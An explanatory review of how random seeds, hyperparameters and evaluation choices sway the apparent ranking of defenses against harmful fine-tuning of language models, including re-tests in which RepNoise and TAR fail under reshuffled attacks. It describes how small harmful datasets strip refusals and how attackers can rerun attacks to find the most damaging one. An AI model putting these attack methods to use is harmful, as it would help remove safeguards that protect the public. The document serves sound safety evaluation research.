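# How much random seeds and hyperparameters decide which safety fine-tuning defense appears best

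## How fine-tuning defenses are built, attacked and ranked

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task or customer. Developers also use it for safety training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines most such requests. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that, intentionally or not, makes a safety-trained model start complying with harmful requests again.

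Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, which are methods meant to keep a model safe through fine-tuning. They rank these defenses by a harmfulness score, which is either the share of test prompts that draw a harmful response or the average harmfulness of the responses (lower is safer). The gaps between defenses are sometimes only a few points. A gap that small can come from a better method, but it can also come from a lucky seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices), more careful tuning of one method than of its rivals, or an attack that happens to suit the winner.

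### Why safety training comes undone

The best-known demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own interface for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets without harmful content also weakened refusals, though less. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the responses in the new dataset, and the training objective has no term that rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

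Refusal is also fairly shallow, because standard safety training often mainly affects the first few tokens (word fragments) of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from this finding. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) concluded that protecting those early positions would make safety harder to remove. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the damage inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as it was trained on ten harmful examples. Harmful prompts activated the model's refusal-related directions less and less, and the directions themselves moved.

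*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of the accidental case. At first, the updates for a harmless task are almost perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but curvature then bends the updates toward those directions. This drift grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of the drift, so early in training the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. If it follows that rate closely, ten percent more training causes about 46 percent more damage (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Scores taken partway through an attack would then be quite sensitive to small differences between runs.

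### A provider's service and open weights

In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads data, and the provider trains and hosts the model without releasing its weights. The customer controls little besides the data. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, they could change only one setting, the number of epochs, or passes over the data. The provider can screen the data, alter the training or repair the model afterwards. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and it will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

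Anyone can download a model with openly released weights and train it. Access controls do not help, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, because users run the model directly. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, stress that the defender commits to one fixed model before release, while the attacker sees that model and then decides how to train it and for how long. Some limit on the attacker is still necessary, because someone with enough computing power could train an unsafe model from scratch. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give 500 training steps as an example of a reasonable limit.

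A low harmfulness score after an attack is only part of what a defense needs. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists four conditions:

- resistance: harmful training fails outright (the strong form) or takes more steps than the attacker can afford (the weak form)
- stability: the defended model keeps its general abilities
- generalization: the defense works against harmful data that the defender never saw
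- trainability: people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

Attackers also face a version of the stability problem, because a harmful model that has lost its abilities is of little use to them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10 percent.

### When defenses act

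Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Only a defense built in beforehand can protect open weights, since anything later requires control of the training. Five methods recur throughout the literature, and all but Lisa act before fine-tuning:

- Huang, Hu and Liu's *Vaccine* (2024) trains the model to keep refusing while its internal activations are under artificial disturbance, so that harmful data shifts them less later on.
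- RepNoise, from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues' *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes the activations that harmful text produces toward random noise, which leaves an attacker less to recover.
- Huang, Hu and colleagues' *Booster* (2024) simulates one step of harmful training and penalizes the progress that this step makes.
- TAR, from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates longer fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model remains safe after them.
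- Huang, Hu and colleagues' *Lisa* (2024) alternates between safety data and the customer's data during fine-tuning, with a penalty that limits how far the weights drift in each phase.

Methods applied after fine-tuning repair the damaged model through further safety training or edits to selected weights. Many more methods of every type exist, and Zloczower and colleagues classify fifteen by their training objectives.

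### One comparison from start to finish

The *Booster* paper ranks defenses in a typical way. It compares Booster with Vaccine, RepNoise and Lisa, and with an undefended baseline, which is the same model after plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals, put through the same attack.

They first built the defended model. Starting from Llama-2-7B, they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, for 20 epochs on 5,000 refusals, with another 5,000 harmful examples for the simulated attack. Booster minimizes

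f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α·g)]

where w stands for the weights, f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful responses, and g is the gradient of h scaled to length one. The bracket is thus the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of size α, and λ sets how heavily that drop counts. The authors chose λ = 5 and α = 0.1. Both are hyperparameters, settings that somebody fixes before training, as are the adapter's size and the number of epochs. Chance decided which examples they drew, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data. The defense seed is the number that fixes the random choices at this stage.

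The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples. By default, 900 of these came from a harmless task and 100 from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. Each complete fine-tuning is called an attack run. The researchers chose the harmless task, the share of harmful examples and the length of training. The selection and order of the examples were again random, controlled by the attack seed.

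Each attacked model then answered 1,000 BeaverTails instructions that it had not seen in training. The evaluator chooses the source of the prompts, the template around them and the decoding rule. The prompts are sampled at random, and so is the wording of the answers unless the evaluator uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

The judge that scores the answers differs between papers. *Booster* used a moderation model that labels each answer as harmful or not, and its harmfulness score is the percentage labeled harmful. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5, while Hossain and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request. A StrongREJECT average of 0.3 does not mean that 30 percent of answers were harmful, so scores from different papers often cannot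 go into one ranking.

Finally, the authors averaged the scores and ranked the defenses. These are the Llama-2-7B scores for each harmless task in the attack data: movie-review sentiment (SST2), news topics (AGNEWS), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general instructions (AlpacaEval).

| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (undefended) | 33.7 | 30.7 | 14.8 | 40.7 | 29.98 |
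| RepNoise | 32.1 | 27.3 | 16.6 | 36.5 | 28.13 |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 25.2 | 3.7 | 43.4 | 25.15 |
| Lisa | 23.7 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 14.3 | 14.98 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 36.7 | 14.63 |

Booster has the best average, by 0.35 points. It wins clearly on two tasks, loses narrowly to Vaccine on GSM8K and loses to Lisa by 22 points on AlpacaEval, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a different winner. The GSM8K order is also uncertain. In the paper's appendix, with one harmful example in ten, Booster comes first with 9.5, ahead of Lisa at 10.0 and Vaccine at 10.5. The main table's GSM8K column probably shows a milder attack, because its SFT and RepNoise figures match the appendix's figures for one harmful example in twenty. Each result is a single number, with no indication of how much it would change under another seed.

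### Chance and choice

Results can vary by chance when only the seed changes and every other setting stays fixed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same harmless dataset with the same settings, could end with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Seeds can also change individual predictions without changing the average. In an example from *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), two seeds gave the same 60 percent accuracy, although only 20 percent of the predictions overlapped.

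The defender's and attacker's choices can both matter far more. When Huang and colleagues raised Booster's λ from 20 to 100, its harmfulness score rose from 5.2 to 77.2. Booster's score also rose from 3.8 to 50.9 when the attacker used 2,500 fine-tuning examples instead of 500.

Seeds, defense hyperparameters and attack hyperparameters need different treatment. Differences between seeds are luck, so it is natural to average results over several seeds. A defender can fairly tune hyperparameters and keep the best setting, provided that tuning ends before the final test and rival methods get comparable tuning. An attacker can also tune hyperparameters, and will keep whichever setting does the most damage. Defenses against deliberate attackers should therefore be compared by worst-case score, the highest harmfulness score over a stated set of attack runs. Hossain and colleagues approximate this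 score with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack.

The attack seed can be left to chance or selected by an attacker. A customer who damages a model by accident fine-tunes it with one random seed, so the average over attack seeds describes that risk well. An attacker who has the weights can repeat the attack with ten seeds and keep the most harmful result.

### Measuring the spread

Suppose an evaluator attacks one defended model five times, changing only the attack seed, and gets harmfulness scores of 7, 8, 9, 12 and 14 percent, with a mean of 10 percent.

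The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The squared distances (9, 4, 1, 4 and 16) add up to 34. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives 2.9 points. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 2.9/√5 = 1.3 points. With more runs, the standard error shrinks, while the standard deviation approaches the true spread.

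A 95 percent confidence interval extends on both sides of the sample mean by a multiple of the standard error. For five runs with roughly bell-shaped scores, the multiple is 2.78, which gives an interval from 6.4 to 13.6. If evaluators repeated the set of five runs many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true mean.

A standard error covers only what varied between the measurements. Booster's 9.5 percent on GSM8K comes from 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.095 × 0.905/1,000), or about 0.9 points. That is larger than the half-point gap between Booster and Lisa, even though it excludes variation from both seeds.

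### One checkpoint and the method behind it

Repeatedly attacking a released checkpoint (one saved set of weights) can show precisely how that checkpoint behaves, but not how others produced by the same method would behave. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made this point in *The MultiBERTs* about BERT, an older language model that many studies had examined using a single checkpoint. They released 25 BERT checkpoints trained with different starting weights and data order so that researchers could test claims about the training procedure.

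The arithmetic is simple for defenses. Let D be the standard deviation that comes from the defense seed and A the one that comes from the attack seed. If an evaluator builds m defended models and attacks each k times, the standard error of the overall mean is

√(D²/m + A²/(m·k))

If D = 4 and A = 3 points (invented but plausible values), ten attacks on one model give a standard error of 4.1, while the same number of attacks split evenly across five models gives 2.0. An evaluator with only one model also cannot estimate D, so they would report a standard error of about 0.9 (3/√10) based on the attack runs alone.

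Even large evaluations may run each setting only once. Hossain and colleagues tested five checkpoints released by the defenses' developers and separately rebuilt seven defenses on each of three base models. This distinguishes the released checkpoints from the published training methods, but each rebuilt pairing of defense and base model is still a single training run. Zloczower and colleagues ran 72 attacks on defended models with one seed each, and note that their three learning rates are separate attack settings, not repetitions.

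How many defended models need testing depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to use a particular released model needs to test only that checkpoint. One successful attack on it is also enough to refute a claim that it resists such attacks, as happened with RepNoise and TAR. Showing that one method is better than another requires several defended models per method. This is practical for defenses of Booster's size. Huang and colleagues report 1.86 hours to build a defended model and 0.10 hours to attack it, so ten independent builds with one attack each would take roughly 20 hours.

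## How much scores move when only the seed changes

### From the seed to the score

The training program makes its random choices using a number generator that starts from the seed. In fine-tuning with an adapter, the seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of one of the adapter's matrices, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) explain in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

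The order of the training examples determines which ones share a batch, the small group used to compute one update. Suppose an attack uses 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, in batches of ten. Batches contain one harmful example on average, but about 35 percent contain none. Depending on the seed, several batches with many harmful examples may fall near the start of training or near the end.

The adapter's starting values matter in a less obvious way. The usual adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses W + BA. B starts at zero and A starts with random values. The product is therefore zero at first, and the model behaves identically under every seed. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate. After one step of plain gradient descent, B equals −ηGAᵀ, and the weights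 have changed by

−η · G · AᵀA

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −ηG. The factor AᵀA keeps only the parts of the gradient that lie along A's few rows, and those rows differ between seeds. Two attack runs with the same data but different seeds therefore move in somewhat different directions from the first step.

Later steps can widen the gap, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued. A fine-tuning attack starts from weights well past the early phase of training but adds a new adapter, so it is hard to say how much of this sensitivity applies to it.

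Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness. GPUs split long sums across many processors, and the order in which they add the partial results can vary. Because of rounding, that order can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. To test how far such differences can grow, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model twice with the original seed and bit-identical starting weights. They gave the models the same safety training and recorded how often each complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around refusals. Compliance rates correlated at 0.985 between models built on one pretraining run, at 0.844 between models from repeated runs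 of one seed, and at 0.814 between models from different pretraining seeds. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985. Rounding differences have far more time to grow during pretraining on 100 billion tokens than during a short attack, so the effect on a fine-tuning score should be smaller, but publishing the seed still does not guarantee that someone else will get the same score.

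The last step is how differences in the weights change the score. When a model is almost evenly split between refusing and answering, a slight change in the probabilities of the first few tokens switches it from one to the other. If these flips were independent across prompts, they would mostly cancel out over several hundred prompts. But a seed can also make a model slightly more compliant on many prompts at once, and adding prompts does not average that out.

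### Fraser and colleagues' five seeds

The most direct measurement of this effect after fine-tuning is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council. They fine-tuned two instruction-following models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two harmless general-purpose datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset for five epochs with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after every epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the questions in the two datasets. Every run used adapters, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

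Each checkpoint answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 risk categories. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfilled, according to a judge that SORRY-Bench's developers had trained on human labels. Fraser and colleagues generated answers at two temperatures, which control how random decoding is. At temperature 0, decoding is effectively greedy, so differences between the five runs come from training. Sampling at temperature 0.7 adds randomness from decoding.

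The widest range was the one mentioned earlier, from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 prompts. It appeared when they trained Llama on Dolly for four epochs. They give it as an example of the two kinds of randomness compounding at temperature 0.7, so the seed alone did not produce all nine points.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of decoding from that of training. If the model complied with every prompt with the same probability of 77.5 percent, sampling the answers would give the score a standard deviation of √(0.775 × 0.225/440), or 2.0 points. This is an upper limit, because any mixture of easier and harder prompts with the same average gives a smaller value. Five normally distributed scores with that standard deviation typically span 4.6 points, about half of the observed range. A span of nine points suggests a total standard deviation of about 3.9, in which case decoding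 would account for at most about a quarter of the variance and training for the rest. However, 0.73 to 0.82 is the widest of 20 ranges at this temperature (four pairs of model and dataset, at five epochs each). Chance probably widened it, and the usual spread between seeds is smaller.

Some of the effects are large compared with this spread. Fine-tuning on the original datasets substantially raised the harmfulness of both open models in every case, whatever the seed. Training Llama on its own answers did much less damage than training it on the datasets' original answers. The effect of temperature is smaller and looks less reliable. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one model of each kind could have concluded the opposite.

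Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini five times on Alpaca through OpenAI's service, at $17.42 per run. The fine-tuned models were safer on average than the original, probably because OpenAI had added its own safeguards, but their scores still varied widely at both temperatures. They ask reviewers to consider that five runs of one model may be more valuable than single runs of five models.

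These results all come from varying the attack seed. The models had no special defense and the data was harmless, so they measure accidental damage to ordinary models. They do not show how much a defense varies when its developers rebuild it.

### Seed spread in papers from 2026

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *SafeEvo*. They limited safety training to a small set of neurons, under one percent of the model, that they had linked to refusal. As a control, they trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They ran both versions with four training seeds on each of three models and measured harmful compliance on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public test set. They did not run a fine-tuning attack afterwards, so the spread reflects what a defense seed would contribute before any attack.

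| Model | Refusal neurons, mean ± SD | Random neurons, mean ± SD | Gap | 95% interval over prompts | 95% interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.48 ± 3.27 | 20.28 ± 6.00 | 14.80 | 11.48 to 18.55 | 6.4 to 23.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.32 ± 5.51 | 19.81 ± 3.43 | 8.49 | 4.72 to 12.42 | 0.5 to 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.35 ± 2.44 | 12.58 ± 7.00 | 7.23 | 3.77 to 10.85 | −1.8 to 16.3 |

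Yu and colleagues computed the published interval over prompts by repeatedly resampling the 159 prompts. It shows how the gap might change with other prompts but the same trained models. The interval in the last column shows how the gap might change if someone trained the models again. It is calculated from their means and standard deviations, assuming independent runs and equal spread in both groups (the multiple for two groups of four is 2.45). These intervals are more than twice as wide as the published ones, and the one for Mistral includes zero. The Llama result is secure because even the best run in a larger set of 18 random-neuron runs scored 11.32, worse than the worst refusal-neuron run at 8.81.

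The same paper shows that a single run can make a method look better than it does on average. Its main table gives the method a score of 6.92 on Qwen and 2.52 on Mistral, while the averages over four seeds are 11.32 and 5.35. On Llama the two figures are close, at 5.66 and 5.48.

Chang and colleagues' estimate is steadier because they trained many more models. They took 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 data mixtures, and gave each run the same safety training twice, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples. The seed accounted for 19 percent of the variance in average compliance with jailbreak prompts (interval 11 to 37 percent), the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the data mixture for 49 percent. A single model typically lay 3.44 points from its mixture's mean, so the order of the safety examples contributed a standard deviation of about 2 points. Each model answered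 every prompt 20 times, so decoding added little noise. The seed mostly changed how often these models complied and had little effect on which prompts they complied with, since the correlation across prompts between a model's two versions averaged 0.984 over the mixtures.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while answering ordinary political questions. They repeated three of their data recipes with a second seed and compared the two runs after each of up to 12 epochs. The largest gaps between seeds were:

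- 8.0 points in refusals of harmless prompts from the XSTest collection, or 20 prompts out of 250
- 6.5 points in refusals of harmless political prompts close to the intended boundary
- 4.1 points in refusals of political manipulation, and 3.1 points on a separate set of such requests
- 2.3 points in harmful answers on three general safety tests.

They sampled answers at temperature 0.6, so these gaps also include some decoding noise. The spread depended heavily on the score. After 12 epochs, the standard deviation was 1.1 points for a recipe with 20.6 percent harmful answers and 0.1 points for a recipe with 0.2 percent. Scores close to 0 or 100 percent have almost no room to vary, so a defense that works completely or fails completely will look stable under any seed, and the seed matters most for defenses in between.

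Kirouane and Petrocheilos cleanly tested the effect of the seed in a large model, though they measured accuracy rather than safety. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, with identical data and settings, and scored each run with greedy decoding on 1,000 questions. The runs reached 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Sampling error for a test of that size was about ±3.4 points, and they estimated the variation from training at roughly twice that. The control required one additional training run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

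Two of their three runs agree closely and the third failed badly, so the scores do not look like a bell curve. The failed run's logic score fell to 35.6 from about 55, and 41 percent of its answers lacked the final line that the scorer looks for, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the others. If safety scores behave this way too, two or three attack runs could easily miss the rare run that causes most of the harm. The spread also depended on the measure, since all three models reasoned in Greek equally consistently despite the gap in logic scores.

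Most papers have less evidence about seed variation. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined Vaccine and Booster into one defense and tested each configuration in one unseeded run on ten prompts, so a single answer moves the refusal rate by ten percentage points. For this reason, the paper presents its result as an observed pattern. *HARC* (2026), which introduces another safety-training method, uses three seeds for its own method and one for each trained rival. *SHARD* (2026) lacked the resources to retrain every model, so it kept the trained adapter and sampled its answers five times, which measures decoding noise but not the effect of the training seed.

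Error bands in a plot may not show variation between seeds either. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shades the standard deviation over four adapter settings, which are chosen rather than random.

### What two to five seeds can tell

A standard deviation calculated from a handful of runs is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, the chi-square distribution gives a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation, expressed as a multiple of the measured one.

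| Seeds | True SD as a multiple of the measured SD | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | López-Ávila and colleagues |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos; *HARC* |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | Yu and colleagues |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | Fraser and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | |

The true value behind the 4.4 points in the Greek experiment could thus be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7, according to the interval Kirouane and Petrocheilos report. López-Ávila and colleagues likewise say that two seeds are enough for a sensitivity check but not for a robust estimate of variance. Two seeds can show that a result is unstable if their scores are far apart, but similar scores are only weak evidence of stability.

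Four seeds also cannot show that one method's scores vary less than another's. In the *SafeEvo* comparison, the largest standard deviation, 7.00, is nearly three times the smallest, 2.44, but groups of four runs could differ by that much even if the true spread were the same. Combining the groups gives a more precise estimate of the spread. If all six share one true standard deviation, the best estimate is 4.9 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 7.2.

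These studies suggest that the standard deviation of a mid-range safety score across seeds is often 2 to 5 points, though their models, tests and training procedures differ too much for a precise figure. With a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs of the same method would differ by 3.4 points on average.

### Older measurements

Researchers knew that the seed alone could change scores well before safety fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT many times on standard language tasks, changing only the seed. Scores varied considerably, especially on small datasets. The best run did much better than the average run, and on some datasets it matched newer models with improved pretraining. A team that trained many times and published its best run could therefore appear to have found a better method.

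The seed's effect on scores varies greatly by task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, scores across five seeds had a standard deviation of 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22) on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. On QQP, a far larger set of question pairs, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points (a variance of 0.07). No seed was consistently better than the others.

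In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) asked which sources of randomness matter most. They studied five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they ran training 200 times, varying only that source. To measure numerical noise, they did another 200 runs with every seed fixed. The experiments took about eight GPU-years.

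The choice of data was the largest source of variance. Bootstrapping varied this choice by drawing a new training set from the available examples with replacement and testing on the examples left out. The starting weights and the order of the data each generally caused less than half as much variance as the choice of data. Automatic hyperparameter searches, repeated 20 times with different random choices, caused about as much variance as the starting weights. The sources interact, so their variances do not add up. Their combined variation was about as large as the typical published improvement over the previous best method.

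### Whether the old proportions hold for safety scores

The ranking of variance sources from older tasks does not seem to carry over to safety fine-tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data caused more variance than either the starting weights or the data order, and that the limited size of the test set explained most of the variance from resampling. In the *SafeEvo* comparison, with 159 prompts and scores between 5 and 20 percent, limited test size gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The spread between seeds is 4.9 points, or about 3.6 times the variance. Some of that spread may be decoding noise, since the paper gives no temperature for the models' answers. However, the Greek experiment used greedy decoding and also found more variation from training than from the choice of questions.

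One likely reason is that the older models were trained for accuracy, so training pushes an image classifier toward the correct labels whatever the seed. When someone fine-tunes a chat model on harmless instructions, the loss doesn't measure refusals, so two runs can fit the data equally well but differ in safety. This would not explain the spread in *SafeEvo*, where the models were trained to refuse, but those models had to generalize from one set of harmful requests to another.

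The comparison is also incomplete because the safety studies by Fraser and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues kept the training examples the same when they changed the seed. The choice of training examples was the largest source of variation in the older work. In an attack with only 100 harmful examples, drawing a different hundred could change the result considerably, which would make the total spread larger than the spread over seeds in these papers.

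Dodge and colleagues' finding about small datasets probably does apply, which is concerning. Fraser and colleagues saw their spread with 14,624 training examples, while many harmful fine-tuning attacks use ten to a few thousand. The results of such attacks may vary more from seed to seed, unless the attacks are so strong that every run ends near the maximum score. The studies above don't settle this, because none of them changes the attack seed on a model with a built-in defense. Researchers did change it when they repeated the tests of RepNoise and TAR.

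## What happened when the tests of RepNoise and TAR were repeated

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran published attacks on RepNoise and TAR with different attack seeds. They chose these two defenses because the developers had clearly described the expected attacker and what would count as failure. Both teams wanted to protect open weights from deliberate fine-tuning, so the run in which a defense performs worst matters most. Qi and colleagues attacked the developers' released checkpoints, so the differences between runs come from the attack alone.

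### RepNoise with the data shuffled

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples at each of three learning rates. A small classifier estimated the probability that each answer to 300 test questions was harmful, and the harmfulness score is the average of these probabilities. Over the six attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the model with RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13. None of the other methods, including Vaccine, resisted all six attacks. Rosati and colleagues reported RepNoise's resistance as statistically significant (p < 0.001), but each score came from one attack run, so the significance test could not account for variation between attack seeds.

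The attack's code presented the examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so changing the seed affected almost nothing and repeating the attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the same checkpoint, code, hyperparameters, data and classifier, and only switched on shuffling. They then ran each attack with five seeds.

At the middle and highest learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Its scores differed from the published RepNoise scores by about 60 points on a scale of 100, whereas the standard deviations in the studies of ordinary safety training were mostly 2 to 5 points. The published scores were within the range of the reruns, and Qi and colleagues got the same scores as Rosati and colleagues when they turned shuffling off again. The original measurements were therefore correct for one order of the data,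 but an attacker could break the defense by trying a few other orders.

### The RepNoise developers' three seeds

Rosati and colleagues had already seen that the random seed affected results. Their appendix gives harmfulness scores for three seeds under three of the attacks. The last column of the table below shows the undefended model's scores from their main results.

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Undefended |
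|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle learning rate, 1,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Highest learning rate, 1,000 examples | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Highest learning rate, 10,000 examples | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The paper's main results use seed 42, the only one of the three seeds with which the defense withstood all of these attacks. Under the strongest attack, the average over the three seeds is 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.38. In each run the defense either held almost completely or failed completely, so neither number reflects a typical run.

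Rosati and colleagues do not specify whether the seed applied to the defense training, the attack or both. It probably applied to the defense training, since the attack used a fixed order and RepNoise draws random noise and random batches during training. If so, RepNoise would be sensitive to both seeds, because the appendix mostly measures variation from the defense seed, and Qi and colleagues measured variation from the attack seed on one checkpoint.

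The appendix is inconsistent about seed 17. According to its text, the model with this seed withstood attacks with 10,000 examples at every learning rate low enough to leave its writing fluent, but the table gives 0.77 for one of those attacks. The text and the table may describe different training runs, but in both, some seeds produce a much weaker defense than others.

Rosati and colleagues say they left out an average over seeds "because of this hyper sensitivity", which they acknowledge as a limitation. This is a poor reason, since readers of the main results needed to know about the sensitivity. They also write in that passage that the seeds "were cherry-picked", but the word "not" is probably missing. In the same sentence they say they used the standard seed of 42 throughout, and elsewhere they report choosing it at random without optimizing it.

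Tuning hyperparameters with one seed can favor that seed, even if it was chosen arbitrarily. Rosati and colleagues searched a grid of defense hyperparameters, apparently with seed 42, and kept a setting that worked well. Part of that success may have depended on the seed, in which case the same setting would tend to do worse with other seeds.

### TAR and the overridden seed

Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR at the same 2025 conference as the re-evaluation. Their main test concerns hazardous knowledge rather than refusals. They train the model to lose knowledge about biological weapons, for example, and then measure whether fine-tuning restores it. They use accuracy on WMDP, a test of expert knowledge related to weapons with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25 percent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they started from, answers about 70 percent of the biosecurity questions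 correctly, and the TAR version answers 28 percent correctly before any attack.

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues ran three of these attacks five times each for 1,000 steps, using the developers' code and released checkpoint. The developers had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on biosecurity questions back to about 45 percent. All three figures fell within the range of the reruns, but the best rerun of each attack exceeded 60 percent. The test has 1,273 questions, so the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.4 points, far too small to explain the difference.

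TAR's code was set to shuffle the data, but a function in a standard software library could replace the user's seed with a default or put the data back in sequential order. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the library.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the fault in a revision of their paper. They also found that, because of it, the original test attacks used only data orders that had occurred in the simulated attacks used to train TAR.

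They then repeated a 1,000-step attack with five properly shuffled orders. The attacks made little progress in the first 500 steps under every order, but the results varied much more after that. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and reports 500-step attacks, each averaged over three seeds. After these attacks, average accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 35.2 percent for TAR, 61.3 percent for the next-best defense and 70.5 percent for the undefended model. TAR therefore still outperformed the other defenses after the correction, at least on average in the shorter attacks.

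### Other changes to the evaluation

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with their own code, built on a widely used training library. With this code, the attacks on both defenses were more consistent and generally more successful, and RepNoise did no better than the undefended model.

For RepNoise, the new code changed the loss and the decoding method as well as the training software. The original attack code counted the loss on every token, including the question and the padding that fills short examples up to a common length. Qi and colleagues counted it only on the answers, so the whole training signal went toward producing harmful responses. They also sampled the model's answers instead of using greedy decoding. Sampling is unlikely to explain the result, because Rosati and colleagues had found differences of at most 0.02 between the two decoding methods under three attacks.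 The change in the loss is a more plausible cause, but Qi and colleagues did not test it separately.

Qi and colleagues also found that about 75 percent of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data for defense training and the attack. This flaw turned out not to matter much, because RepNoise again scored about the same as the undefended model when they used new attack and test sets with no overlap.

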